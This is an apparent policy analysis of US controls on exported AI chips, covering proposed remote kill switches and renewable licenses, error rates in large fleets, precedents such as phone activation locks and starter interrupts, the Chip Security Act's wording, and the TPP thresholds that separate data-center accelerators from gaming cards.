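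A stop command is nearly useless against a smuggler, who can block it by keeping the chip off outside networks. Serious proposals therefore use licenses that must be renewed, so a chip that can't reach the issuer stops working when its license expires. An attacker might not need the issuer's key to stop licensed chips, because taking the issuer's servers offline for longer than the license period would be enough.

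An issuer can also cut off millions of people by mistake. On December 6, 2018, Ericsson software in the British mobile network O2 failed because a certificate in it had expired. Up to 32 million people lost mobile data for most of a day.

Reducing a chip's performance disrupts some users more than others. In a large training job, thousands of chips exchange results after each step and wait for the slowest one. A single chip running at 1% of its normal speed could slow the whole job to about that speed until the operator removed it. A small company using one slowed chip to answer customers' questions might still provide a basic service.

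### How mature the technology is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative." The ratings most relevant here are:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| License renewal using existing commercial attestation | Near-term |
| License renewal that resists a skilled attacker who has the chip | Requires R&D |
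| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

"Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.

The most detailed design for an off-switch comes from the researcher James Petrie. It would place thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. A block generates a random number, which the issuer includes in a signed license so that nobody can reuse an old license. The license adds to a usage allowance that falls as the chip runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disrupts the circuitry it controls, making the chip useless.

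Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks the budget looks tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. The greater danger is that such a government could insert a flaw during design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run.

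A RAND report describes a simpler proposal, "offline licensing," in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its license expires. It resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to activate features in processors they already have. Intel On Demand is good evidence that a processor can enforce a license, but weaker evidence that it can do so against a smuggler who tampers with the hardware.

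Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, these chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. The controls also couldn't affect chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

### What a small error rate does to a large fleet

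Suppose every chip needs a new license each day, and the renewal wrongly fails for one chip in 10,000. A fleet of a million chips would lose an average of 100 a day. If the issuer took a week to correct each mistake, about 700 would be off at any time.

A job that needs 10,000 chips at once has a much bigger problem. If the failures are independent, meaning that one chip's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely, the chance that at least one of those chips fails on a given day is

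**1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

To get the daily risk down to 1%, the issuer would need an error rate of about one in a million.

However, operators of large clusters already deal with frequent failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost five a day, so the license failures would increase interruptions by about a fifth. Training software saves its progress regularly, and an operator with spare chips could restart fairly quickly.

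The risk to each cluster depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If each mistake instead disabled a whole 10,000-chip cluster, and this happened to one of the fleet's 100 clusters every 100 days on average, the fleet would still lose an average of 100 chips a day. The daily risk for any one cluster would fall from 63% to 0.01%, but spare chips wouldn't help when a mistake did happen, because the entire cluster would be off.

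A grace period works well against independent errors. If a chip stops only after three daily renewals fail, the chance of three such errors in a row is one in a trillion. But if someone has typed the wrong company into a list, every retry will fail for the same reason, and the operator will need a person with the authority to restore service within hours. A longer grace period also gives a smuggled chip more time to run.

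### How little the four precedents offer

The closest equivalent in food law is USDA's power to halt a meat plant by withdrawing its inspectors. The plant loses permission to produce meat for sale, but its machines still work, and the company can appeal within the department. Withdrawing permission wouldn't stop a data center in China, which doesn't need American permission to use the results of a computation.

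Export denial orders cut off future supplies. In April 2018, BIS barred the Chinese telecom manufacturer ZTE from receiving American goods after the company made false statements to the U.S. government. Within a month, ZTE had suspended its main operations because it depended on American components and software. BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and agreed to other conditions. The order wasn't a remote shutdown, because the equipment that ZTE had already sold kept running.

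Interception law requires access to communications but doesn't disable devices, and a gun's serial number doesn't stop the gun from firing. New Jersey did try to mandate "smart guns", which only an authorized user can fire. Its 2002 law would have barred the state's dealers from selling any other kind of new handgun, starting about three years after a smart gun first went on sale anywhere in the country.

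New Jersey's law gave gun-rights supporters a reason to keep the first smart gun off the market. In 2014, dealers in California and Maryland backed away from selling the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked only near a special watch. The Maryland dealer had received death threats. New Jersey's attorney general then decided that the pistol didn't meet the law's definition of a smart gun, and in 2019 the state replaced the mandate with a requirement that dealers stock at least one approved model. In 2017, a hacker showed that a few cheap magnets could make the iP1 fire without its watch.

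Smart guns lock locally, not on an official's command, so they are technically only loosely comparable to chips that can be disabled remotely. The incentives are more similar, because a chipmaker that opposes off-switches has a reason not to develop one if Commerce can require any mechanism that becomes feasible. A government that wanted the technology might have to pay for the research itself.

### Stolen phones and stolen harvesters

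Mobile carriers can block a stolen phone by its IMEI, a 15-digit number that identifies the handset. The owner reports the theft, and the carrier adds the number to a blacklist that it shares with other carriers. An owner who finds the phone can ask the carrier to remove the number. A secondhand buyer has a harder time getting it removed, because they may have no relationship with the carrier that listed it.

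The blacklist stops a phone from connecting to networks that check it, but the phone still works otherwise. London's Metropolitan Police told a parliamentary committee in 2025 that about three-quarters of the phones stolen there go abroad, many to China. An AI chip would be even harder to block this way, since a data center in Shenzhen doesn't need an American network to run it.

A lock built into a phone can keep working after the phone is taken abroad. In 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock, which requires the owner's password before anyone can set up a stolen iPhone again. Over the next six months, iPhone robberies fell 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London compared with the previous six, according to a 2014 report by New York's attorney general. Thefts of Samsung phones rose over the same period, so a general fall in phone theft is a less likely explanation, although two short periods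 can't rule out other causes. California later required manufacturers to include a similar lock, on by default.

Phone locks are probably the best evidence that disabling stolen goods can deter theft. But a phone's owner controls the lock and wants it to work, whereas a lock on a smuggled chip would have to work against the chip's buyer.

In 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer, CNN reported that May. Some went more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked the harvesters remotely. The machines' GPS also showed where they were.

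CNN's account relies mainly on an unnamed local businessman. It isn't clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command. The businessman said the thieves were looking for experts to bypass the lock and could make money from spare parts anyway. Nobody has reported whether they bypassed the lock. That August, a security researcher showed that someone with physical access could take full control of a John Deere display unit, which is not the same as defeating the remote lock.

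The Melitopol case shows that remote disablement can work in another country, during a war, without help from the local authorities. The decision was also unusually easy, because the dealer knew who owned the machines and turning them off harmed no honest user.

### Cars that won't start

A starter-interrupt device lets a lender remotely prevent a borrower's car from starting after a missed payment. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that lenders had installed these devices in about two million American vehicles. Lenders argued that the devices let them offer loans to people with bad credit. They may be right, since disabling a car remotely is much cheaper than sending someone to repossess it.

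Remote disabling also makes it easier to cut off a borrower too soon. The *Times* interviewed a Las Vegas mother who couldn't drive her sick daughter to an emergency room because her lender had disabled her car when she was a few days behind on her payments. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued an auto-loan company, USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars thousands of times, including when borrowers weren't in default.

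In one clear case of stolen access, a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to get into the dealer's system in 2010. More than 100 customers found that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns wouldn't stop honking. Police traced the attack to him after the dealer reset its passwords.

The lender controls the switch that disables the car, and in many places the borrower's only immediate recourse is to call the lender. California is stricter with dealers that make their own loans, requiring them to disclose the device, warn the buyer before using it, and let the buyer restart the car for at least 24 hours in an emergency. A chip rule that allowed shutdowns would need similar protections, because a shutdown could cut off a hospital that rents computing power and has no part in its provider's dispute with BIS.

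### Services withdrawn under sanctions

American companies also turn off software and online services when sanctions forbid them to serve a customer. These cases are closest to chips in that a company disables the product to comply with a government's rule.

In October 2019, Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts because of a US executive order. Designers and journalists would have lost software unrelated to the Venezuelan government. On the day of the planned shutdown, Adobe announced that it had obtained a US license to continue service. The users had no practical way to apply for that license themselves.

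In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. India hadn't imposed those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled. A smaller customer might not have been able to afford to sue so quickly.

| Case | Who controls the switch | Who can get it reversed |
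|---|---|---|
| Phone blacklist | Carriers, after the owner reports a theft | The owner, through the carrier |
| Phone activation lock | The owner, through the manufacturer's system | The owner |
| Farm machinery | The dealer or manufacturer | The rightful owner |
| Starter interrupt | The lender | The borrower, usually by asking the lender |
| Services under sanctions | The company, following a government's rule | The company or customer, through a license or a court |

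Remote disabling has the best record when the owner requests it. An off-switch for exported chips would be used against the owner, as the devices in cars are, and foreign owners would often have to appeal to the government that ordered the shutdown.

### What the bill says about kill switches

In May 2025, Foster planned to propose preventing chips from starting without a valid export license, according to Reuters. Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act*, which Foster co-led that month, instead told Commerce to study possible additions to location checks, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. That wording could cover both slowing and stopping them.

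The original bill required Commerce not only to study the additional mechanisms but also, within two years of finishing its assessment, to mandate any it found appropriate. The bill contained no clause about kill switches.

Huizenga's June 2026 text dropped the study of modifying functionality and changed "shall" to "may." It also added a rule of construction that bars interpreting the Act as directing the Secretary to require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in permitted places).

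The June text of the chip bill neither bans nor requires a kill switch, but people on both sides of the debate have misread the bill. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, wrote that the March version's clause "ensures" that required mechanisms don't affect how chips function. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, wrote that the chip bill "mandates a kill switch."

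Because of the clause, nobody could use Commerce's duty to require "reliable verification" as proof that Congress had ordered it to install off-switches. But the clause does not forbid Commerce from installing them.

Whether the Act would let Commerce require a kill switch depends on the stage. The first rule must provide a way to verify whether anyone has diverted a chip, which a kill switch can't do by itself. At the later enhancement stage, Commerce must examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and may then require the mechanisms it considers appropriate. A future Secretary could argue that these include a renewable license.

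Opponents would reply that Congress mentioned kill switches because it didn't want them, and that the text also requires the Secretary to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. The opponents' reading seems better, but courts might never decide the question because export-control rules receive so little judicial review.

The text also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact, so BIS might try to use existing law to require a shutdown feature as a condition of an individual export license. The clause wouldn't stop a chipmaker from adding the feature voluntarily.

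If Congress wants to rule out kill switches, it should say that Commerce may not require them under this Act or any other export-control authority. Changing "direct" to "direct or authorize" would close only the gap within the Act.

O'Grady's main target was a separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would let CISA order leading AI companies to add mechanisms for slowing, suspending or shutting down their AI systems. This differs from disabling a chip remotely, because a company can shut down a model running on its own servers even if it can't disable a chip it has sold.

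### The Chinese summons

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. It demanded documentation of the alleged backdoors, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

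Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the company repeated the denial within a week. No one, including the regulator, has published evidence of a backdoor.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists many kinds of equipment that use its processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. The list is a good argument against putting an off-switch in every NVIDIA product, but it is less relevant to the Chip Security Act, which covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers.

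By December 2025, media reports suggested that China had blocked H20 imports because of the backdoor investigation (The National, 2025). The security concern may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But a bill in the US Congress that proposes to study something very similar to the alleged backdoor makes that pretext more convincing.

Losing Chinese customers might not trouble the bill's supporters, many of whom want to sell China fewer chips. The harm to relations with friendly countries is a stronger objection. O'Grady argues that Europe is already developing alternatives to American technology, and that kill switches would reinforce European fears that Washington could turn that technology off at will.

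Those fears have some basis. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The court is only one institution, but it made this decision after the loss of a single email account. A government might react more strongly to the possible loss of a national computing center.

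One proposal is to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one country to abuse the power, but a single reluctant government could delay action while a smuggled chip kept running.

### The case for disabling smuggled chips

The strongest argument for disablement is that detection alone leaves a smuggled chip working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defending the Chip Security Act, says a chip with location software would keep processing AI work normally even if someone moved it. That reassures honest buyers, but a smuggler who has already been paid may not care if the chip misses a location check.

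Courts and export officials can punish the people they catch, but they can rarely recover the chips. A case can also outlast the years when a chip is most valuable. If the chip needed a renewable license, it would stop working within weeks of a refused renewal, without a raid or an extradition. More importantly, a buyer in Shenzhen would pay much less for a chip that might soon stop working. The fall in iPhone robberies after Apple introduced Activation Lock suggests that this kind of deterrence can work.

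But a license doesn't show where a chip is. A front company in Malaysia could keep requesting renewals and pass them on to chips in China. To prevent this, the issuer would have to check the chip's location before each renewal, which is the kind of geofencing the June text names.

That combination would also turn location errors into shutdowns. A compliant data center near the Chinese border, in Hanoi for example, could fail the check just because its network was slow. An error rate that is tolerable when a failed check leads to a phone call would be far too high if each failure disabled a computer.

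Export rules already provide a less drastic sanction than remote disabling. They forbid companies to service an item they know was exported illegally. If a chip missed a location check and investigators confirmed that it had been diverted, Nvidia and its resellers could be put on notice to refuse repairs, replacement parts and technical support for that serial number. No chip would need an off-switch, and a mistake wouldn't halt anyone's work immediately.

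Refusing to service smuggled chips would have a slow and incomplete effect. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips, including one that handled up to 500 a month. Smuggled hardware would cost more to run, but a well-equipped buyer could probably keep most of it working until newer chips made it obsolete.

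## Where data-center controls end and general-purpose computing begins

Location checks, inspections and refusals to repair can apply only to chips that a rule covers. Deciding which chips to cover is difficult because gaming cards do much the same arithmetic as the accelerators that train AI models. American export rules classify a chip by its speed, its speed per square millimeter, and whether it was designed or marketed for data centers.

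### How the regulation measures a chip

The limits are in entry 3A090 of the export control list. BIS printed the whole entry in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Data sheets already count that way, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip has different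 scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

The other measure is performance density:

**performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters**

Only silicon made with non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors. A data-center chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

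| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density limits stop a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. A chip with an eighth of an H100's speed and area would score about 1,980, well under 4,800, but the entry would still cover it because it would be as dense as the H100. Nvidia's H20 was large and slow enough to fall just outside every row, with a score of 2,368 on 814 square millimeters of silicon and a density of 2.9.

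The rules are looser for a chip not designed or marketed for data centers. It falls under 3A090 only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever its density. Even then, the exporter may be able to use a license exception instead of getting a license. For one version of the exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks in its guidance for a data sheet showing how the company designs and markets the chip. Each notification can name only one end user and can't include a distributor, so this version is of little use to a shop selling gaming cards.

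### Seven Nvidia chips

These scores come from the speeds that Nvidia publishes.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Density | Sold for | Under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | Data centers | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | About 2,000 at 4 bits | About 8,000 | 10.7 | Workstations | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | 8.9 | Gaming | Yes |
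| RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 8.7 | Gaming | Yes |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,187.5 at 4 bits | 4,750 | 6.3 | Gaming, in China | No |
| RTX 4090 D | 588.5 at 8 bits | 4,708 | 7.7 | Gaming, in China | No |
| L4 | 242.5 at 8 bits | 1,940 | 6.6 | Data centers | Yes |

The commonly quoted round figures, 15,800 for the H100 and 5,300 for the RTX 4090, are therefore right. They are easy to overstate by a factor of two because Nvidia often advertises the speed a chip reaches when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that it can skip. The regulation counts only the speed without that shortcut.

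Nvidia made the two "D" cards for China, and both score within 2% of the limit. They came out about a year apart, so the limit has kept the score of the fastest gaming card Nvidia designs for China almost unchanged.

Among less powerful chips, whether 3A090 applies depends heavily on marketing. The entry covers the L4, a small data-center card, because of its performance density. It doesn't cover the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card that uses the same chip design with more of it switched on, even though that card has a total processing performance of about 2,560 and a higher performance density than the L4.

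TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, which helps a great deal in running large models. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives its speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832, the same as the H100's. BIS has begun to correct for this with its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which lets officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have started with the products it was willing to consider and set the limit to include them.

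### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States tried to control computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes the limits for "tier 3," a group of 50 countries, including China, where Congress later required post-shipment visits. From January 1996, a military buyer there needed a license for a computer of 2,000 MTOPS, and a civilian buyer needed one above 7,000. From early 1998, exporters also had to notify the government before selling a civilian buyer a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, the same level that triggered the visits.

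Ordinary computers soon caught up. In October 1999, Motorola's 400 MHz G4 processor, which Apple used in the cheapest Power Mac G4, was rated at 2,469 MTOPS. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and the narrator called Pentium PCs "harmless." But PCs had similar ratings, according to GAO's figures: AMD's 700 MHz Athlon reached 2,130, and a PC with two of Intel's newest Pentium III chips reached 3,177.

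Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* overstates the restriction when it says the government banned exports of the Mac to these countries. A civilian in China or India could still buy one if the exporter gave notice and no agency objected, because the machine was far below the civilian licensing limit.

The White House anticipated this problem in July 1999, when it predicted that tens of thousands of machines at the 2,000 level would be on sale within months. It raised the civilian licensing limit to 12,300 immediately, but the 1998 defense authorization act delayed any change to the notification level until about 180 days after a report to Congress, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), now BIS. The new notification level of 6,500 therefore did not take effect until early 2000, and Apple sold its "supercomputer" in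 the meantime.

The civilian limit for tier 3 rose again to 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 by January 2001. A year later it reached 190,000, which was 27 times the 1996 limit and meant it had doubled about every 15 months.

The President's 1999 report to Congress justified raising the limits by arguing that computers up to the new limits were too widely available to control, even though it found that computers at every speed had military uses. GAO thought the report exaggerated foreign competition and criticized it for not defining its key terms. GAO also found that the report hadn't assessed how the faster computers would affect national security, although Congress had asked for that.

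Most of the paperwork was for sales that officials had little reason to stop. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved the sale of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, and only 141, or 3.4%, needed a license.

If officials leave a speed limit unchanged, it covers more ordinary products every year, even though no one decided to extend it. In the 1990s, the limit covered desktop computers because the government was slow to change it. Critics of chip rules usually worry instead about an agency that keeps extending its power.

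### When a gaming card will match an H100

The RTX 5090 came out in January 2025 with 42% of an H100's total processing performance (TPP). To match the H100, gaming cards need 2.36 times the TPP, or about 1.24 doublings. When they reach that level depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Trend | Doubling time | Gaming card matches H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 machine-learning chips, measured by Epoch AI in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023) | 2.3 years | Late 2027 |
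| Nvidia's top gaming card, 2020 to 2025 | 2.8 years | Mid-2028 |
| Nvidia's top gaming card, 2022 to 2025 | 6.7 years | 2033 |

The middle row is probably the best guide because it covers two generations of this product. But TPP rose only 27% in the latest generation, so 2028 is more likely to be too early than too late.

The H100 and RTX 5090 would not be interchangeable even if their TPP matched. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 on the RTX 5090, and special links to other chips that the RTX 5090 lacks. Those links can matter as much as processing performance for training a large model on thousands of chips.

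Even so, by then any card with more than about 30% of the top card's speed would exceed a fixed limit of 4,800. In Nvidia's RTX 50 series, the cards above that share are the 5090, the 5080 and the 5070 Ti. BIS would have to either raise the limit, which would let China buy faster chips, or require licenses to export fairly ordinary gaming computers.

BIS could delay that choice by indexing the limit, for example to half the speed of the best accelerator on sale in the United States. But the limit would then rise as chips got faster, even if the danger hadn't changed. An amount of computing that is enough to design a weapon is still enough after faster chips come out. Indexing therefore suits a policy of keeping China a fixed distance behind better than one of keeping a particular capability out of reach.

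### What the bill leaves out

The Chip Security Act starts from the same list entries but excludes products that aren't for data centers, a limit added during drafting. Huizenga's original bill of May 2025 would have required location verification for every exported product under 3A090, including an RTX 4090 in a gaming computer, and it had no clause about chips in the United States. Under a July 2025 draft on the U.S. House website, the Secretary "is authorized to modify" the definition to cover only products marketed for AI data centers. In the June 2026 text, the Secretary "shall routinely modify" it to keep other products out.

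The June text by Huizenga states the data-center limit in three places, and the wording differs each time:

- A rule of construction says that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms for products not designed or marketed for "artificial intelligence datacenter use."
- The instruction to keep modifying the definition refers only to "datacenter use."
- An exclusion removes chips, "or products containing" them, that are not designed or marketed for a data center. It also removes central processors and network switches.

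The Act does not define "data center." An accelerator sold for weather forecasting is used in a data center, but arguably not an AI data center, so the Act might or might not require a mechanism for it. The exclusion also applies to a "covered integrated circuit," while the Act's main duty concerns a "covered integrated circuit product." A court would probably treat the two terms as the same, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "product" to the exclusion.

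Under the "designed or marketed" test, a chip can avoid the data-center controls only if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so a manufacturer can't exempt a data-center chip just by changing its marketing. But the text doesn't specify whose marketing counts, and a reseller could advertise gaming cards for server use without the manufacturer's approval.

The domestic limit is also a rule of construction, stating that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to apply requirements to covered products in the United States. Like the clause on kill switches, it is weaker than a prohibition. But the rest of the text supports the domestic limit more strongly, because the Act's main duty applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

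### Gaming cards in servers

A standard RTX 4090 is poorly suited to a server because it is about three slots wide and its fans blow hot air around inside the case. In late 2023, workshops in China were reportedly moving the chips and memory from these cards onto narrower boards, with coolers that push the air out of the back. Some later versions had 48 gigabytes of memory instead of 24. Nvidia's license for its gaming-card software prohibits most use in data centers, but this is unlikely to deter someone already evading export controls.

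If a company in Malaysia builds a server with eight RTX 4090s and sells it to data centers, the server falls under the control list's entry for computers, 4A090, because each card has a total processing performance above 4,800. The Act would probably cover the server because the company markets it for data centers.

If the company used eight RTX 4090 Ds instead, the server would fall outside both entries, even though its combined TPP of about 37,700 would exceed that of two H100s. 3A090 doesn't cover the card, and under a note in the entry, chips excluded this way don't count when classifying the computer that contains them. Commerce could try to include the server as a "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" item. That would be a sensible reading for a server built to do an accelerator's work, but the same reasoning could also apply to a university's rack of gaming cards.

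BIS already has one way to avoid relying on labels. Since January 2025, a factory making an advanced processor for someone else has had to presume that the chip is a controlled data-center chip. An approved designer can overcome the presumption with a data sheet or similar statement, and the factory or an approved packaging company can overcome it by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption applies only to chip factories and packaging companies, not to shops selling graphics cards.

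### AI computers that sit on a desk

Small AI workstations are a harder case because their makers sell them for AI work outside data centers. Nvidia's DGX Spark, which went on sale in October 2025 for about $4,000, is small enough to hold in one hand. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, and buyers can connect two to run larger models. Its TPP of roughly 2,000 is below the 4,800 limit, and Nvidia sells it for desktop use, so it is outside 3A090.

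The DGX Station, which Nvidia announced in March 2025, is a deskside computer that contains a GB300, a data-center chip with more than twice the TPP of an H100. Export rules cover the GB300 because of its speed. But the Chip Security Act excludes "products containing" a covered chip if they are not designed or marketed for a data center, and a seller could argue that the DGX Station fits this exclusion.

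Commerce could answer that the chip inside a desk-side machine is itself designed for data centers, so it needs a mechanism wherever someone installs it. That is reasonable, but it would make the words "products containing" almost meaningless. If the seller won, smugglers would have a good reason to buy desk-side machines and take out the chips. Congress should decide this before the machines become common. It could exclude a product only if the chip inside would also be excluded when sold separately.

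### Pooled consumer machines

Three RTX 4090s have the same combined TPP as one H100, so matching 10,000 H100s would take about 30,000 gaming cards. Getting them to work together is the difficult part. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, and the machines must exchange a 16-bit number for each one, or 20 gigabytes in total, after every training step. Sending that much data takes less than a twentieth of a second at the speed of the H100's links and about 27 minutes on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

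Researchers have reduced this problem by having machines exchange results less often. With an exchange every 500 steps, the 27 minutes averages out to about three seconds per step. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread across three continents. Those machines contained H100s, so the project showed that training can work over slow connections, but did not show that gaming cards can replace data-center chips. The largest models would still be very difficult to train this way.

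Running a trained model is easier to spread across many machines than training one, because each machine can answer different questions with its own copy. If pooled gaming cards became a serious source of computing for China, tracking them would require putting a mechanism in millions of consumer devices, which would bring back the privacy problem of *Carpenter*. Limits on large sales to one buyer would cover most of the same risk without tracking consumer devices.

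### How the domestic limit could erode

If lawmakers extend the Act to chips in the United States, the most likely reason is smuggling out of the country. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that people in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. If a chip never officially leaves the country, nobody expects to have to check its location abroad. After a few such cases, lawmakers could reasonably argue that location checks should begin at the first sale.

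The technology might already be in place by then, because manufacturers may prefer to sell the same version at home and abroad, as some did with encryption. An American company reselling its old accelerators abroad would also need them to have the mechanism at the time of export. The Act's domestic limit restricts what the government may demand under the Act but does not restrict the chip's capabilities.

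Congress can remove the limit at any time, however it is worded. The executive branch can also act under an existing law. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report large computing clusters in the United States, including their locations. Ansari notes that the initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 100,000 at 16 bits, so it would have affected very few companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

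The order required reports about clusters, not software in chips, but it shows that a president can order domestic location reporting without a new vote in Congress. The risk to the data-center limit is that Commerce could weaken it through interpretation, as the FCC did with CALEA and ATF did with gun kits. Congress could protect both limits by barring any agency from requiring a location mechanism in an excluded product, or in any chip in the United States, under this Act or any existing law.

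### Four places to draw the line

Speed and marketing are the boundaries in current law. A rule could also use the size of the facility or the links between chips.

| Boundary | Easiest way around it | Bystanders caught | How an agency can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | Sell a chip just under the limit, or combine weaker ones | Gamers and designers, more each year if the limit is fixed | Publish a new number |
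| Marketing | Sell the chip for games or desks | Few at first | Reinterpret an undefined phrase |
| Facility size or power | Divide the chips among buildings or companies | Scientific and financial computing | Change the number, or what counts as one facility |
| Chip-to-chip links | Slow the links, or do work that needs little communication | Scientific computing, and gamers later | Publish a new number |

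Chip speed is the easiest boundary to check. Anyone can calculate it by multiplying two figures from a data sheet, and the January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples before chips go to China. The speed limit is also easy for BIS to change. In January 2025, BIS published a table with a line that mistakenly applied a license requirement to everything in 3A090 except the most powerful group. It corrected the line 26 days later, without asking for comments first. This quick process was useful for fixing a mistake, but BIS could also use it to lower the limit from 4,800 to 3,000.

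A change to a numerical threshold is visible in the regulation, but an agency can reinterpret "marketed for a data center" without changing the text. This makes marketing the weakest boundary against scope creep, although it currently does the most to keep gaming cards out of the system. It would work better as one piece of evidence than as the whole test.

Facility size matches the danger more closely, because one accelerator in a laboratory can't do what 10,000 can do together. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a one-megawatt site could run about 700. But Ansari points out that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for it.

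A facility limit also can't determine which chips need a mechanism, because the manufacturer has to install the software before it knows whether a chip will end up in a small laboratory or a huge data center. Facility size is better for deciding who has to answer checks. BIS already uses facility size for a similar purpose in the remote-access rule.

Among current products, chip-to-chip bandwidth distinguishes gaming cards from data-center chips better than any other feature. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips over dedicated links. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no such links and use the computer's standard PCIe connection, at about 64 and 128 gigabytes per second, which is enough for gaming.

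The United States has already tried and abandoned a boundary based on link speed. The October 2022 rule covered only chips whose links reached 600 gigabytes per second, so it didn't cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, which ran at 400. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By then Chinese companies had bought many of these chips, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

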